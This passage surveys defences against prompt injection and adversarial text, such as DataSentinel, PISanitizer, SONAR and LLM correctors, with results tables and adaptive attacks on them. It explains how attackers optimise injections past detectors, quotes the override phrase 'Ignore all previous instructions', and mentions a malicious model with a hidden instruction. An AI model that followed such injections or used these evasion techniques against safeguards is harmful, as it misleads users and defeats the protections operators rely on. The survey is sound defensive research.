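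In adaptive tests of DataSentinel, the attacker knew everything except the secret. DataSentinel caught every instance of a handwritten attack that told the model to repeat the designated text if asked to, and otherwise to follow the attacker's instruction. In an optimised version, the attacker could change the whole text and tuned it using random stand-in secrets. DataSentinel missed at most 6% of these attacks on six of the seven tasks, compared with 18% to 53% for the untrained method.

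The exception was sentiment analysis, where DataSentinel missed 87% of attacks. The attacker's task was also sentiment analysis, so the attack only had to change the model's answer, not divert it to another task. Liu and colleagues point out that such an attack is in effect an ordinary adversarial input, which can work without any instruction. A spammer likewise wants a language model used as a spam filter to do its usual task but get the answer wrong. Known-answer detection can't be expected to catch a well-chosen synonym that causes this.

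DataSentinel also did badly on long documents. In Geng and colleagues' tests, it flagged every clean document in all six datasets, probably because its training texts were short and thousands of words of ordinary prose are enough to keep the model from repeating the secret. Results for other detectors vary widely too. PromptGuard, a small classifier from Meta, flagged 60% to 100% of clean short texts in Liu and colleagues' tests. In Geng and colleagues' tests, it flagged no clean documents but missed 50% to 99% of the injections. The two teams may have used different versions of PromptGuard or different rules for what counts as an alarm.

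Data that contain legitimate instructions can also cause false alarms, according to Liu and colleagues. A chatbot user may paste in a document along with notes on how to handle it, and a detector that sees only the pasted text cannot determine whether the user wrote the notes.

### PISanitizer: following every instruction on purpose

DataSentinel can only accept or reject a text. PISanitizer (Geng et al., November 2025) also uses a model that is easy to divert, but it deletes the words that divert the model.

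1. The system gives Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, the document and tells it to do anything the document asks.
2. The model produces one token of its answer.
3. For each token k in the document, the system reads the attention weights, which measure how strongly the model drew on that token when it produced the answer. It averages them over the H attention heads in each layer and takes the highest layer:

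   s_k = max over layers l of (1/H) Σ_h a_k(l, h)

4. It smooths these scores along the text, finds the peaks, and joins peaks that are fewer than 10 tokens apart. If the highest-scoring group exceeds a threshold, the system deletes it.
5. It repeats the process up to five times, in case there are several injections, then sends the cleaned document to the protected model.

Prompting the model to follow any instruction helps separate the attacker's words from useful ones. Ordinary prose contains few instructions, so few of its words attract much attention under this prompt. When Geng and colleagues used the user's real question instead, the model attended to the passages that answered it, and the system deleted some of them. The score on clean documents fell from 59 to 42 out of 100 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require information from several documents.

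The table compares PISanitizer with three other systems that remove text. PromptLocate searches the document piece by piece with a detector based on DataSentinel, and DataFilter is a model trained to copy a text without its injected instructions. The retrieval task is to identify which of 30 paragraphs a summary describes.

| System | HotpotQA score, clean | Combined attack success (%) | GCG attack success (%) | Retrieval score, clean |
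|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 59 | 66 | 96 | 100 |
| PromptArmor (GPT-4o) | 59 | 53 | 82 | 100 |
| PromptLocate | 46 | 5 | 5 | 27 |
| DataFilter | 48 | 27 | 28 | 33 |
| PISanitizer | 59 | 1 | 2 | 100 |

The attack columns report results on HotpotQA. PromptLocate stops most attacks but deletes so much ordinary text that it ruins the retrieval task, and it takes more than ten minutes per document. PISanitizer adds about two seconds and removes less than one token on average from a clean document. When a document contains an injection, PISanitizer deletes 90% of the attacker's tokens, and 80% of the tokens it deletes are the attacker's.

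The remaining 20% is useful text. On code completion, the score was 37 under the combined attack, compared with 42 on clean files. Geng and colleagues suspect that this task is more sensitive to missing tokens. On short texts, question-answering scores were 86 with an injection and 92 without. A few wrongly deleted words are a larger share of a short passage.

PISanitizer can protect a rented model because it takes attention weights from a separate open model. Without a defence, GPT-5 obeyed at most 13% of combined attacks on five of the six tasks, but 68% on code completion. PISanitizer reduced all six rates to zero. Zhong, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, also delete tokens based on attention, but they read it from the protected model itself and train a small detector to label each token. They report better results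 than 15 other defences. Their method needs access to the protected model's internals, so a service that rents GPT-5 could not use it.

Geng and colleagues argue that attackers face a dilemma because an instruction a model is more likely to follow also attracts more attention and is easier to delete. They tried six adaptive attacks on HotpotQA, including repeating the injection three times, telling the model to do nothing if it received PISanitizer's instruction, and placing ten X's between the injected tokens to break up the peaks in attention. None succeeded more than 4% of the time.

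These tests are less demanding than they look. Some of the changes weakened the attack, and the version with the X's succeeded only 35% of the time even without a defence. In one optimised attack, the program had to find text that the protected model would follow but that drew little attention from the open model. Geng and colleagues found it difficult to meet both conditions with their search. A better search might succeed, so the low figure may partly reflect the limits of GCG.

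### Comparing sentences with the user's request

Both DataSentinel and PISanitizer feed the attacker's text to a language model. Datta, Umble and colleagues argue in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) that a detector built on a language model inherits the weaknesses of the model it is supposed to protect. As evidence, they used GCG, without knowing the secret, to find a 20-token ending that got nearly every injected text past DataSentinel.

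This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues' finding that DataSentinel missed at most 6% of optimised attacks on most tasks, but the tests measured different things. Liu and colleagues' attacker also tried to keep the injection working, while Datta and colleagues counted only whether the text passed the detector. Text with an ending that makes every model ignore the injection would also pass, but it would be useless to the attacker. Datta and colleagues' test therefore shows that the detector can be fooled, but not how often an attacker would also get the protected model to obey the injection.

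Their other example is paraphrasing, where a language model rewrites the data to try to make any injection ineffective. In 82.7% of cases, the paraphrasing model carried out the injected task itself. The protected model appeared safe because the instruction never reached it. Datta and colleagues note that this failure may be tolerable if the paraphraser has no access to tools such as email.

Their own system, SONAR, avoids generating text. It uses an entailment model with 184 million parameters, which estimates whether one sentence implies, contradicts or is unrelated to another. Such a model can't carry out an instruction because it outputs only probabilities. For the user's request I and each sentence Sᵢ in the data, SONAR computes

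aᵢ = P(I implies Sᵢ) − P(I contradicts Sᵢ) and

cᵢ = P(Sᵢ contradicts I).

If the request is "Summarise this document", a factual sentence about a company's revenue is unrelated to it, so both scores are near zero. "Ignore all previous instructions" conflicts with the request, which lowers aᵢ and raises cᵢ. The suspicion score is

qᵢ = z(cᵢ) + z(−aᵢ),

where z is the number of standard deviations above the average for that text. SONAR then works in four steps:

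1. It marks sentences whose suspicion score is at least 1.5 standard deviations above the text's average, along with any that read like a command.
2. It extends the marked region to neighbouring sentences that also fit the request poorly.
3. It adds nearby sentences closely tied to the marked ones, such as "Here is my response:".
4. It deletes all of these and joins the remaining sentences in their original order.

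Datta and colleagues compared SONAR with other defences on BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions hidden in several kinds of data. Each cell below gives the attack success rate followed by a score for how well the model did the user's task, both in percent.

| Task | No defence | PromptArmor | DataSentinel | Paraphrasing | SONAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 32.5 / 51.0 | 36.5 / 55.8 | 17.0 / 63.5 | 16.5 / 73.2 | 2.0 / 66.5 |
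| Code | 83.0 / 10.5 | 78.5 / 41.7 | 46.0 / 24.2 | 53.1 / 53.1 | 15.0 / 44.7 |
| Questions | 26.5 / 54.7 | 19.0 / 59.0 | 15.0 / 58.2 | 11.5 / 70.0 | 2.0 / 64.7 |
| Summaries | 32.0 / 45.5 | 30.0 / 52.5 | 16.5 / 31.2 | 13.0 / 65.8 | 0.0 / 69.3 |

SONAR stops the most attacks on all four tasks, but paraphrasing scores higher on the user's task in three of them. Code is hardest for SONAR because it doesn't divide naturally into sentences.

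These success rates come from a language-model judge that counted any sign of the attacker's influence anywhere in the answer. Geng and colleagues' main test counted an attack as successful only if the answer began with the attacker's chosen words. Datta and colleagues object that such a test can miss successful attacks, because a model may do the user's task first and the attacker's afterwards. When they searched the whole answer, two simple attacks succeeded 38% and 22% of the time against SecAlign. PISanitizer deletes most of the injected text, so it should be less affected, but its published attack success rates may still be somewhat too low.

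SONAR damages clean text more often than PISanitizer. If no sentence stands out, SONAR deletes the most suspicious one anyway, unless the text has only one sentence. Across five protected models, this lowered the score on clean inputs by 2.5 to 5.5 points. The clean texts averaged only 2.2 sentences, so losing one often meant losing about half the text, although Datta and colleagues consider the loss of one sentence negligible. Their judge assessed whether the answer addressed the task, not whether its facts were right, so it could have overlooked a missing date or exception.

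Deleting sentences that read like commands is also risky because recipes and manuals consist largely of commands. If SONAR screened messages before a language model checked them for spam, it might delete "Click here to claim £100", the best evidence that the message is spam.

In SONAR's own adaptive tests, no attack succeeded more than 2.4% of the time. One attack mixed fragments of the injection with harmless sentences. It almost never succeeded, but SONAR deleted so much text that the score on the user's task fell to between 67% and 69%. Another added optimised tokens to make an injected sentence appear to contradict the request less. Datta and colleagues say it failed because it lowered the contradiction score cᵢ without affecting aᵢ or the test for commands. A stronger attack would target all three at once.

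Word swaps may well mislead SONAR's entailment model, even though it can't follow an attacker's instructions. The model is a text classifier, and TextFooler fooled classifiers of that kind almost every time in Gupta and colleagues' tests.

### Image classifiers

An attacker can change an image classifier's label by altering pixels too slightly for people to notice. One defense is a language-guided version of the image purification that inspired mask-and-refill. A captioning model first describes the picture. The defense then adds noise to the picture, and a generative model uses the description to remove that noise and, ideally, the attacker's changes with it. This corrects the input without changing the classifier.

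The caption can bias the purifier just as a label in the prompt can bias a text corrector. If the caption describes "a panda on a branch", the purifier may add panda-like detail, and the classifier then only repeats the captioning model's answer. If the attack also fools the captioning model, the purifier may strengthen the wrong answer. A fair test would generate the caption from the attacked picture and let the attacker search for changes that defeat the captioning model, the purifier and the classifier together.

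A vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, can also serve as a detector. It names the main object in a picture, and the service flags the picture if the classifier gives a different label. This detects a possible attack but does not correct it. Ordinary mistakes by either model also cause many false alarms. If each model labels 90% of clean pictures correctly and their errors are independent, their labels differ on at least 18% of those pictures.

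These arguments are based on how the systems work, and measuring how well either method performs would require testing the whole pipeline. A vision-language model could also follow an instruction printed in the picture. Liu and colleagues tested DataSentinel only on text and left models that take other kinds of input to future work.

### Network monitors

Network monitors classify flows, which are records of a connection's packets, bytes, timing and similar features. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (Atif and Ali, 2026) compared two models for separating attacks from normal traffic. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, used the numerical features directly. RoBERTa, a small language model, read each flow as text in the form "FEATURE=value". Both models only classify flows and do not correct them.

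The evasion test moved the features of an attack flow x toward the average normal flow μ:

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εμ

A larger ε makes the attack look more normal. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Test | XGBoost F1 | RoBERTa F1 | XGBoost false alarms | RoBERTa false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same network | 99.7 | 99.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Different network | 81.2 | 65.8 | 27.5 | 77.6 |
| Evasion, ε = 0.2 | 61.9 | 96.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
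| Evasion, ε = 0.5 | 77.2 | 94.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

RoBERTa resisted the evasion much better than XGBoost, but on a different network it flagged more than three quarters of normal traffic. When Atif and Ali swapped the training and test networks, both models did no better than chance. XGBoost processed about 5,800 times as many flows per second as RoBERTa, which matters on a busy network.

Atif and Ali suggest that XGBoost fails abruptly because its trees use fixed cut-offs, and a small change can move a flow across several of them. RoBERTa also received the name of each feature, which may have helped it. They present both explanations as untested. They trained RoBERTa only once per condition and altered the flows with a fixed formula instead of searching for either model's weaknesses. Some of the altered flows might be impossible to produce on a real network.

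A corrector for this attack would have to undo the shift. If it knew ε, it could calculate

x = (x′ − εμ) / (1 − ε),

apart from rounding and features that had reached a limit. With ε = 0.5, this gives x = 2x′ − μ. But applying the same correction to a normal flow would double its distance from the average and might make it look like an attack. The monitor would therefore have to know which flows the attacker had altered, and by how much.

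## Attacks aimed at the corrector

A corrector is a model, so an attacker can search for text that it fails to repair. Researchers have tried this on several defences against prompt injection, but hardly at all on the correctors that protect classifiers. The closest tests let a standard attack program query the corrector and the classifier together. In one test, TextFooler fooled the combined system on 76% of the short film-review sentences that the system would otherwise have labelled correctly. Correctors based on GPT-3.5 have much better published scores, but these were measured on adversarial inputs that the attack program had fitted to the classifier alone.

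### What an attacker may know and see

An attacker who knows nothing about the corrector can only attack the classifier and hope that the altered text still fools it after correction. One who knows that a service cleans up its texts with GPT-4o can use the same model, guess the prompt and test attacks privately. The best-informed attacker has the corrector's exact prompt or parameters. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of defences for image classifiers, calls an attack adaptive if the attacker designs it after the defence is completely specified and uses the details of that defence. By that standard, running an unmodified TextFooler against a defended system is only a first test, because TextFooler draws on the same list of synonyms whether or not a corrector is present.

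Attackers also differ in how much feedback they get. TextFooler needs the classifier's confidence scores, but someone attacking a spam filter may learn only whether a message arrived. Few services would show a user the corrected text. Sultana and colleagues designed an attack that needs only the label and revises each text up to eight times. Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, allowed their attacker ten queries per text and a verdict of true or false.

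Both attacks use a language model to write new versions of the text. With GPT-4o, Sultana and colleagues' more elaborate attack cost about 7 cents per text, and Bethany and colleagues' cost 30 to 50 cents. These costs are high for a spam message sent to one person, but very low per recipient when the same message goes to a million people.

### Four ways a corrector can fail

A corrector may leave the manipulation in. Then g(x′) = x′, and the classifier receives what the attacker wrote. This is most likely when the altered text reads naturally, as it does after BAE's word swaps. ATINTER hardly helped against those swaps, and its training may contribute to the problem. The training data includes ordinary sentences that the rewriter has to return unchanged, so it will probably also return an altered text unchanged if the text looks ordinary enough.

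The corrector may also remove the attacker's wording but introduce another error, such as guessing "terrible" for "t3rrific". A more systematic cause of error is that language models tend to soften hostile text. When Sultana and colleagues had a language model paraphrase manipulated texts, the paraphrasing restored the correct label for 14% to 40% of the spam but at most 8% of the hate speech and toxic comments. They explain that paraphrasing often neutralises hateful intent, so the correction pushes the text further toward the label the attacker wants.

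An attacker can exploit the damage a corrector does to ordinary text without manipulating the input. ATINTER lowers clean accuracy on SST-2 by 0.4 points, so it must turn at least four correct answers per thousand sentences into errors. The number may be higher, because any errors that the rewriting fixes offset some of those it introduces. An average user will rarely write a sentence that the corrector damages, but an attacker can look for one. For example, an attacker who finds that the corrector turns a certain slang insult into small talk can use the insult undisguised.

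Finally, a corrector that follows instructions may follow one in the text it is supposed to repair, as the paraphrasing model in Datta and colleagues' tests usually did. Sultana and colleagues tested the combined attack on language models acting as classifiers. It succeeded between 38% and 100% of the time against Llama-3-70B, depending on the kind of text, but at most 6% of the time against GPT-4o. They attribute the difference to training. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to rank a developer's instructions above text from users, while Llama 3 processes both as a single stream. The choice of model presumably matters as much for correctors, since they process the same untrusted text. Correctors such as ATINTER and mask-and-refill should be largely immune because they were trained to restore sentences or fill gaps, not to follow instructions.

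An attacker can also bypass the corrector. Lin and colleagues describe a malicious language model with a hidden instruction to add ":)" to every sentence before classifying it. LLAMOS cannot prevent this because the model adds the smiley after the correction.

### Why fixed examples flatter a defence

Because an attack program usually leaves its text just past the classifier's decision boundary, almost any rewrite may push it back.

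*Improving the Robustness of Transformer-based Large Language Models with Dynamic Attention* (2023) shows how fragile adversarial texts are. The researchers used TextFooler to turn texts from an Amazon dataset into adversarial inputs, all of which fooled the original model. They then gave the same inputs to randomised versions of that model. Only 33.5% fooled a version with "dynamic attention", and 46.6% fooled a version with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. More than half of the attacks failed against each version, even though the text was unchanged, because the model no longer calculated its answer in the way the attack had exploited.

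The bias has a direction. Let A(x) be the set of altered texts that an attacker is allowed to send in place of x, and let x′_f be the member of A(x) that the attack program found by querying the classifier f alone. A defence passes the fixed-example test on x if

f(g(x′_f)) = y.

To withstand every whole-pipeline attack within the same limits, it needs

f(g(x′)) = y for every x′ in A(x).

Since x′_f belongs to A(x), any defence that meets the second condition also meets the first, but not the other way round. So robust accuracy against a perfect search can never be higher than robust accuracy on fixed examples, and it may be far lower. Suppose 50 altered versions of a review fool the classifier, and the corrector has a 90% chance of repairing each one, independently of the others. The corrector has a 90% chance of passing a test on one fixed version, but it withstands a perfect search only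 if it repairs all 50, which has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Repairs are not independent in practice, because a corrector that recognises one odd synonym will probably recognise similar ones, so the gap should be smaller.

Fixed examples can therefore provide strong evidence that a defence fails, but only weak evidence that it works. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) recommends that researchers spend most of an evaluation on attacks that take the defence into account. It treats attacks that ignore the defence as a useful sanity check that belongs in an appendix.

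Tests of prompt-injection defences have the same problem. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed injection templates with attacks that revise the injection based on how the defended system responds. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, it finds that the fixed templates overstate how robust defences are. The size of the gap is harder to interpret because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on only 40, which the researchers had chosen because they were vulnerable. Some of the increase in successful attacks may therefore come from the choice of cases.

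### Which test each study ran

The table lists the main tests of correctors. The entries for Lin and colleagues and for Bethany and colleagues are inferred from their descriptions of the procedure.

| Study | Corrector | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Mask-and-refill | Whole pipeline, scores visible |
| Gietz and Kalita | MaskPure | Whole pipeline, several kinds of score |
| Gupta and colleagues | ATINTER | Whole pipeline, scores visible, no query cap |
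| Peng and colleagues | GPT-3.5 (Genshin) | Fixed examples |
| Moraffah and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Fixed examples |
| Lin and colleagues | GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 (LLAMOS) | Fixed examples |
| Sultana and colleagues | Paraphrasing | Fixed examples |
| Bethany and colleagues | Simplification by GPT-4o | Fixed examples |

Only small models have been tested against attacks on the whole pipeline, as every test of a large language model uses fixed examples. Cost is a likely reason. TextFooler needed an average of 334 queries per AG News item even without a defence, so attacking 1,000 items with GPT-3.5 rewriting every query would take at least 334,000 rewrites.

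The query counts also confirm that Gupta and colleagues attacked ATINTER and the classifier together. With ATINTER in place, TextFooler's average rose from 81 to 158 queries on MNLI and from 334 to 520 on AG News, whereas attacking the classifier alone would have left the counts unchanged. Some attacks showed little or no increase. DeepWordBug needed 38 queries per SST-2 sentence instead of 35, and BAE needed 60 with or without the rewriter.

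Moraffah and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on fixed examples and compared its results with figures from Li and colleagues' paper, in which the attack program targeted each defended model directly. Those figures cover mask-and-refill and FreeLB, a form of adversarial training. On AG News, with 50 candidate words per swap, FreeLB scored 20.1% and GPT-3.5 scored 81.3%.

These figures cannot be compared because FreeLB was tested on texts designed to fool it, while GPT-3.5 was tested on texts designed to fool a classifier without GPT-3.5. The prompt that produced the 81.3% also contained the correct label. Moraffah and colleagues argue that adversarial training does badly because it prepares a classifier for gradient-based changes, not word swaps, and that may be part of the explanation. A fair comparison would run the same saved texts through every defence, or let TextFooler query each defended system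 while generating its attacks.

Even the classifier's accuracy without a corrector is uncertain. Moraffah and colleagues describe collecting texts that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly afterwards. If the test set contained only such texts, that accuracy was zero, not the 19.4% that they take from Li and colleagues. The plain paraphrase prompt, which scored 52.7%, would then have undone more than half of the successful attacks without telling the language model that the text was suspect. This would be consistent with the result for dynamic attention, where random changes inside the model undid about two thirds.

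### Are rewriters hard to attack?

Gupta and colleagues accept that an attacker could target the rewriter ATINTER but expect this to be difficult. They argue that attacks typically need the target model's output scores, and that an attacker who queries the pipeline never gets ATINTER's. They also argue that small changes to a text-to-text model's input often change its output substantially, which makes the output hard to control precisely. They tested neither argument, and they advise prospective users to check carefully.

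The hidden scores give little protection because the attacker does not need them. The attacker can treat the rewriter g and the classifier f as a single function, f(g(x)), and use the final confidence score to tell whether a change to x helped. All five attack programs in Gupta and colleagues' own tests worked this way and succeeded on about 60% to 77% of the SST-2 sentences that the system had labelled correctly before the attack.

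A service could also hide the classifier's scores and return only a label. This would stop TextFooler in its standard form, which needs the scores, but not attacks that use only labels. Bethany and colleagues describe several years of research on label-only text attacks and test their own on systems that check political claims by searching for evidence and comparing the claim with it. As with ATINTER, the attacker sees only the final answer and cannot tell which stage went wrong. The attack succeeded 20% to 40% of the time against three modern systems, within ten queries per claim. None of the three contains a corrector, so the result shows only that hiding the intermediate steps does not protect a pipeline by itself.

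The argument about control matters if the attacker wants the rewriter to produce one particular sentence. But to fool a classifier, the attacker only needs a rewrite that gets the wrong label, and in a task with two categories there may be many of those. If small changes to the input do cause large changes in the output, each attempt produces a substantially different rewrite and another chance of an error. An attacker may also try to avoid a rewrite altogether by looking for wording that the corrector treats as natural and leaves unchanged.

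### Five rounds of attack and repair

Lin and colleagues come closest to testing a prompted corrector against an opponent that responds to it. They had a second language model alter the sentences LLAMOS corrected, let LLAMOS correct them again, and repeated this for five rounds. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Round | After correction | After the next attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.09 | 56.25 |
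| 2 | 84.38 | 43.53 |
| 3 | 83.59 | 45.93 |
| 4 | 91.41 | 50.34 |
| 5 | 90.63 | 28.13 |

The LLAMOS paper concludes that neither the attacking model nor LLAMOS, the corrector, completely beat the other. But the attacking model does not appear to have targeted the corrector. It was told to change at most two letters so that the classifier would give the opposite label. The instructions did not mention LLAMOS, and the attacker did not search for changes that would survive another correction. The table's right-hand column seems to give the classifier's accuracy on the attacked sentences before LLAMOS processed them.

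In a service that corrects every input, the classifier would never receive those sentences uncorrected. The left-hand column is closer to what would happen in such a service, and it amounts to a series of tests on fixed examples. A test of the whole pipeline would give the attacking model the label assigned after correction and let it try again until that label was wrong.

Some of the attacks also changed the true label. One original sentence said that "You don't have to know music to appreciate" a film's mix of tragedy and romance. The attacker replaced "appreciate" with "depreciate", which turns the praise into a remark about how easy the film is to belittle, so a classifier that labels the new sentence negative is right. The instructions made this likely because they asked for the opposite label without requiring the attacker to keep the meaning.

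LLAMOS changed the word back to "appreciate", and the attacker then made the same swap again. Lin and colleagues note that the two models can get stuck in an endless loop like this. Later rounds therefore repeat some earlier tests, so five rounds provide less evidence than five separate attacks would.

### Trying again

Many correctors have an element of chance. Mask-and-refill hides words at random, and a language model often samples its wording, so the same text may fail on one try and get through on the next. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

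1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At p = 0.2 and n = 10, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The table gives the chance for other values.

| Success rate per try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 20% | 89% | Almost 100% |

The effect of repeated tries depends on how the success rate varies between texts. If every text has a 20% chance of getting through on each independent try, ten tries will succeed on about 89% of texts. If half of the texts get through 40% of the time and the other half never do, the average is still 20%, but ten tries will succeed on only about half of the texts. To measure the effect of repeated tries, a tester has to send each text many times and count how many get through at least once.

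How much this matters depends on how often the attack has to succeed. A fraudulent message has to reach its victim only once, but a post has to pass every check if the platform rechecks it whenever someone reports it.

Taking a majority vote over several corrected copies makes an attacker less likely to succeed by luck. If each of 11 independently corrected copies has a 20% chance of getting the wrong label, the majority will be wrong only 1.2% of the time. An attacker who gets ten tries would then succeed at least once 11% of the time, compared with 89% against a single copy. This fits the large gain that Li and colleagues got from using several copies. But voting does not help against a text that defeats the corrector more than half the time. If each copy is wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 75% of the time.

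### When there is little left to correct

Most tests of correctors use attacks that leave traces such as misspellings, odd synonyms or stray symbols. In Sultana and colleagues' attack, a language model analyses why a text got its label and rewrites the text accordingly. The table shows this attack's results with GPT-4o as the classifier, alongside results for PromptAttack, the 2023 attack that Lin and colleagues used to test LLAMOS. The last column gives the share of the new attack's successful texts that the classifier labelled correctly after paraphrasing. All figures are percentages.

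| Kind of text | PromptAttack success | New attack success | New attacks undone by paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 1.0 | 51.5 | 21.6 |
| Hate speech | 0.0 | 96.8 | 2.2 |
| Toxic comments | 0.0 | 75.0 | 1.4 |
| False news claims | 1.2 | 65.5 | 10.0 |
| Other spam | 0.0 | 47.4 | 25.2 |

PromptAttack hardly ever fooled GPT-4o, so good results against it are weak evidence that a corrector would cope with a current attacker. Detectors mostly missed the new attack, and most attempts to correct it also failed. Paraphrasing undid no more than about a quarter of the attacks in any row of the table. These were fixed examples, which usually favour the defence, so an attack on the whole pipeline would probably have succeeded more often.

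The figures for hate speech and toxic comments need some caution, because where the attack had removed the abuse, a faithful paraphrase should not have restored the original label. The spam results are more informative, because a message can sound respectable and still serve the spammer's purpose.

*Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) also tested an attack against a model protected by GPT-4o rewriting. It reports a maximum success rate of 46.64%, covering two defences: the rewriting and a prompt that warns the model about adversarial inputs. The figure therefore does not show how well GPT-4o did alone.

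Bethany and colleagues found a more promising form of correction. Their attack tended to make claims longer, more hedged and harder to read, so they had GPT-4o simplify each claim before the fact-checking system received it. They told GPT-4o to keep the exact meaning and remove needless complexity and ambiguous qualifiers. The table shows the attack success rate in percent.

| Fact-checking system | No corrector | With simplification |
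|---|---|---|
| Verifact | 40.34 | 20.77 |
| ICL | 30.35 | 10.57 |
| Perplexity | 19.95 | 10.43 |
| ClaimBuster (older system) | 97.02 | 58.28 |

Simplification stopped roughly half to two thirds of the attacks on the three modern systems, but Bethany and colleagues designed it after studying the successful attacks and apparently tested it on the same ones. An attacker who also had to get past GPT-4o could use the ten queries to look for claims that stay misleading when simplified. Removing qualifiers could also harm honest users by changing "the drug might cause headaches" to "the drug causes headaches", which is a different claim.

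### Countermeasures

A limit on queries works best against attacks that need many of them. A cap of 50 per text would stop most of TextFooler's searches on AG News but wouldn't affect Bethany and colleagues' attack, which uses at most ten. That attack reached 60% to 75% of its final success rate within four rounds, so a cap of four would still leave a success rate of roughly 24% to 30% against Verifact. Attackers can also spread their queries over many accounts.

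An attacker may avoid the limit by preparing texts against a different model and sending only the finished ones. This works poorly for word swaps. When Bethany and colleagues tuned word swaps to fool a RoBERTa classifier, at most 3.9% succeeded against the modern fact-checking systems. Sultana and colleagues' rewrites fooled other classifiers 68% to 100% of the time, although the new label may have been correct for some of the milder comments.

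Randomness in the corrector hides which changes help the attacker, but the attacker can average it out by repeating queries. Suppose that a word swap lowers the system's average confidence in the true label by 0.05, while the corrector's random choices typically move each reading by 0.10. A single reading is too noisy to show much, but the average of 16 independent readings has a typical error of 0.10/√16 = 0.025, which is small enough for the attacker to detect the drop much of the time. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* similarly recommends attacking random image defences by averaging over many queries until the gradient is stable. In this example, randomness means the search needs about 16 times as many queries, which gives little protection unless the service also limits queries.

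An ensemble combines several correctors or classifiers, and it helps most when they fail on different texts. Copies of the same model may fail on the same texts. Character normalisation, mask-and-refill and a language model are less likely to fail together, but an attacker who can query the whole ensemble will look for text that defeats a majority of its members.

A simpler option is to classify both the original text and the corrected text. A spam filter could hold a message if either version looks like spam. An attacker would then have to fool f(x) and f(g(x)) with the same text, and the classifier would still receive the original wording of any insult the corrector softened. The drawback is more false alarms, because the filter would also hold a legitimate message if either version looked like spam.

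To keep a corrector from obeying instructions in the text it corrects, a service can put that text in a separate field and use a model trained to give the field lower priority. Sultana and colleagues' results for GPT-4o suggest that this helps, but do not show that it always works. The service can also limit what a successful injection achieves by giving the corrector no access to email or other tools, which it does not need. If the corrector's job is to fix spelling, the service can reject any output that differs from the input by more than a few characters per word, which would block most attempts to replace the whole text. Detectors and sanitisers such as DataSentinel and PISanitizer can screen the text first, and both held up in most of their developers' adaptive tests.

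A defence needs to be tested again whenever it changes. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* notes that an attack is adaptive only if it takes the latest version of the defence into account, and compares a final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on test data. Lin and colleagues present it as an advantage that operators can update LLAMOS's prompt whenever a new trick appears. But each update creates a new corrector, so the old test results no longer show how well it resists attack.
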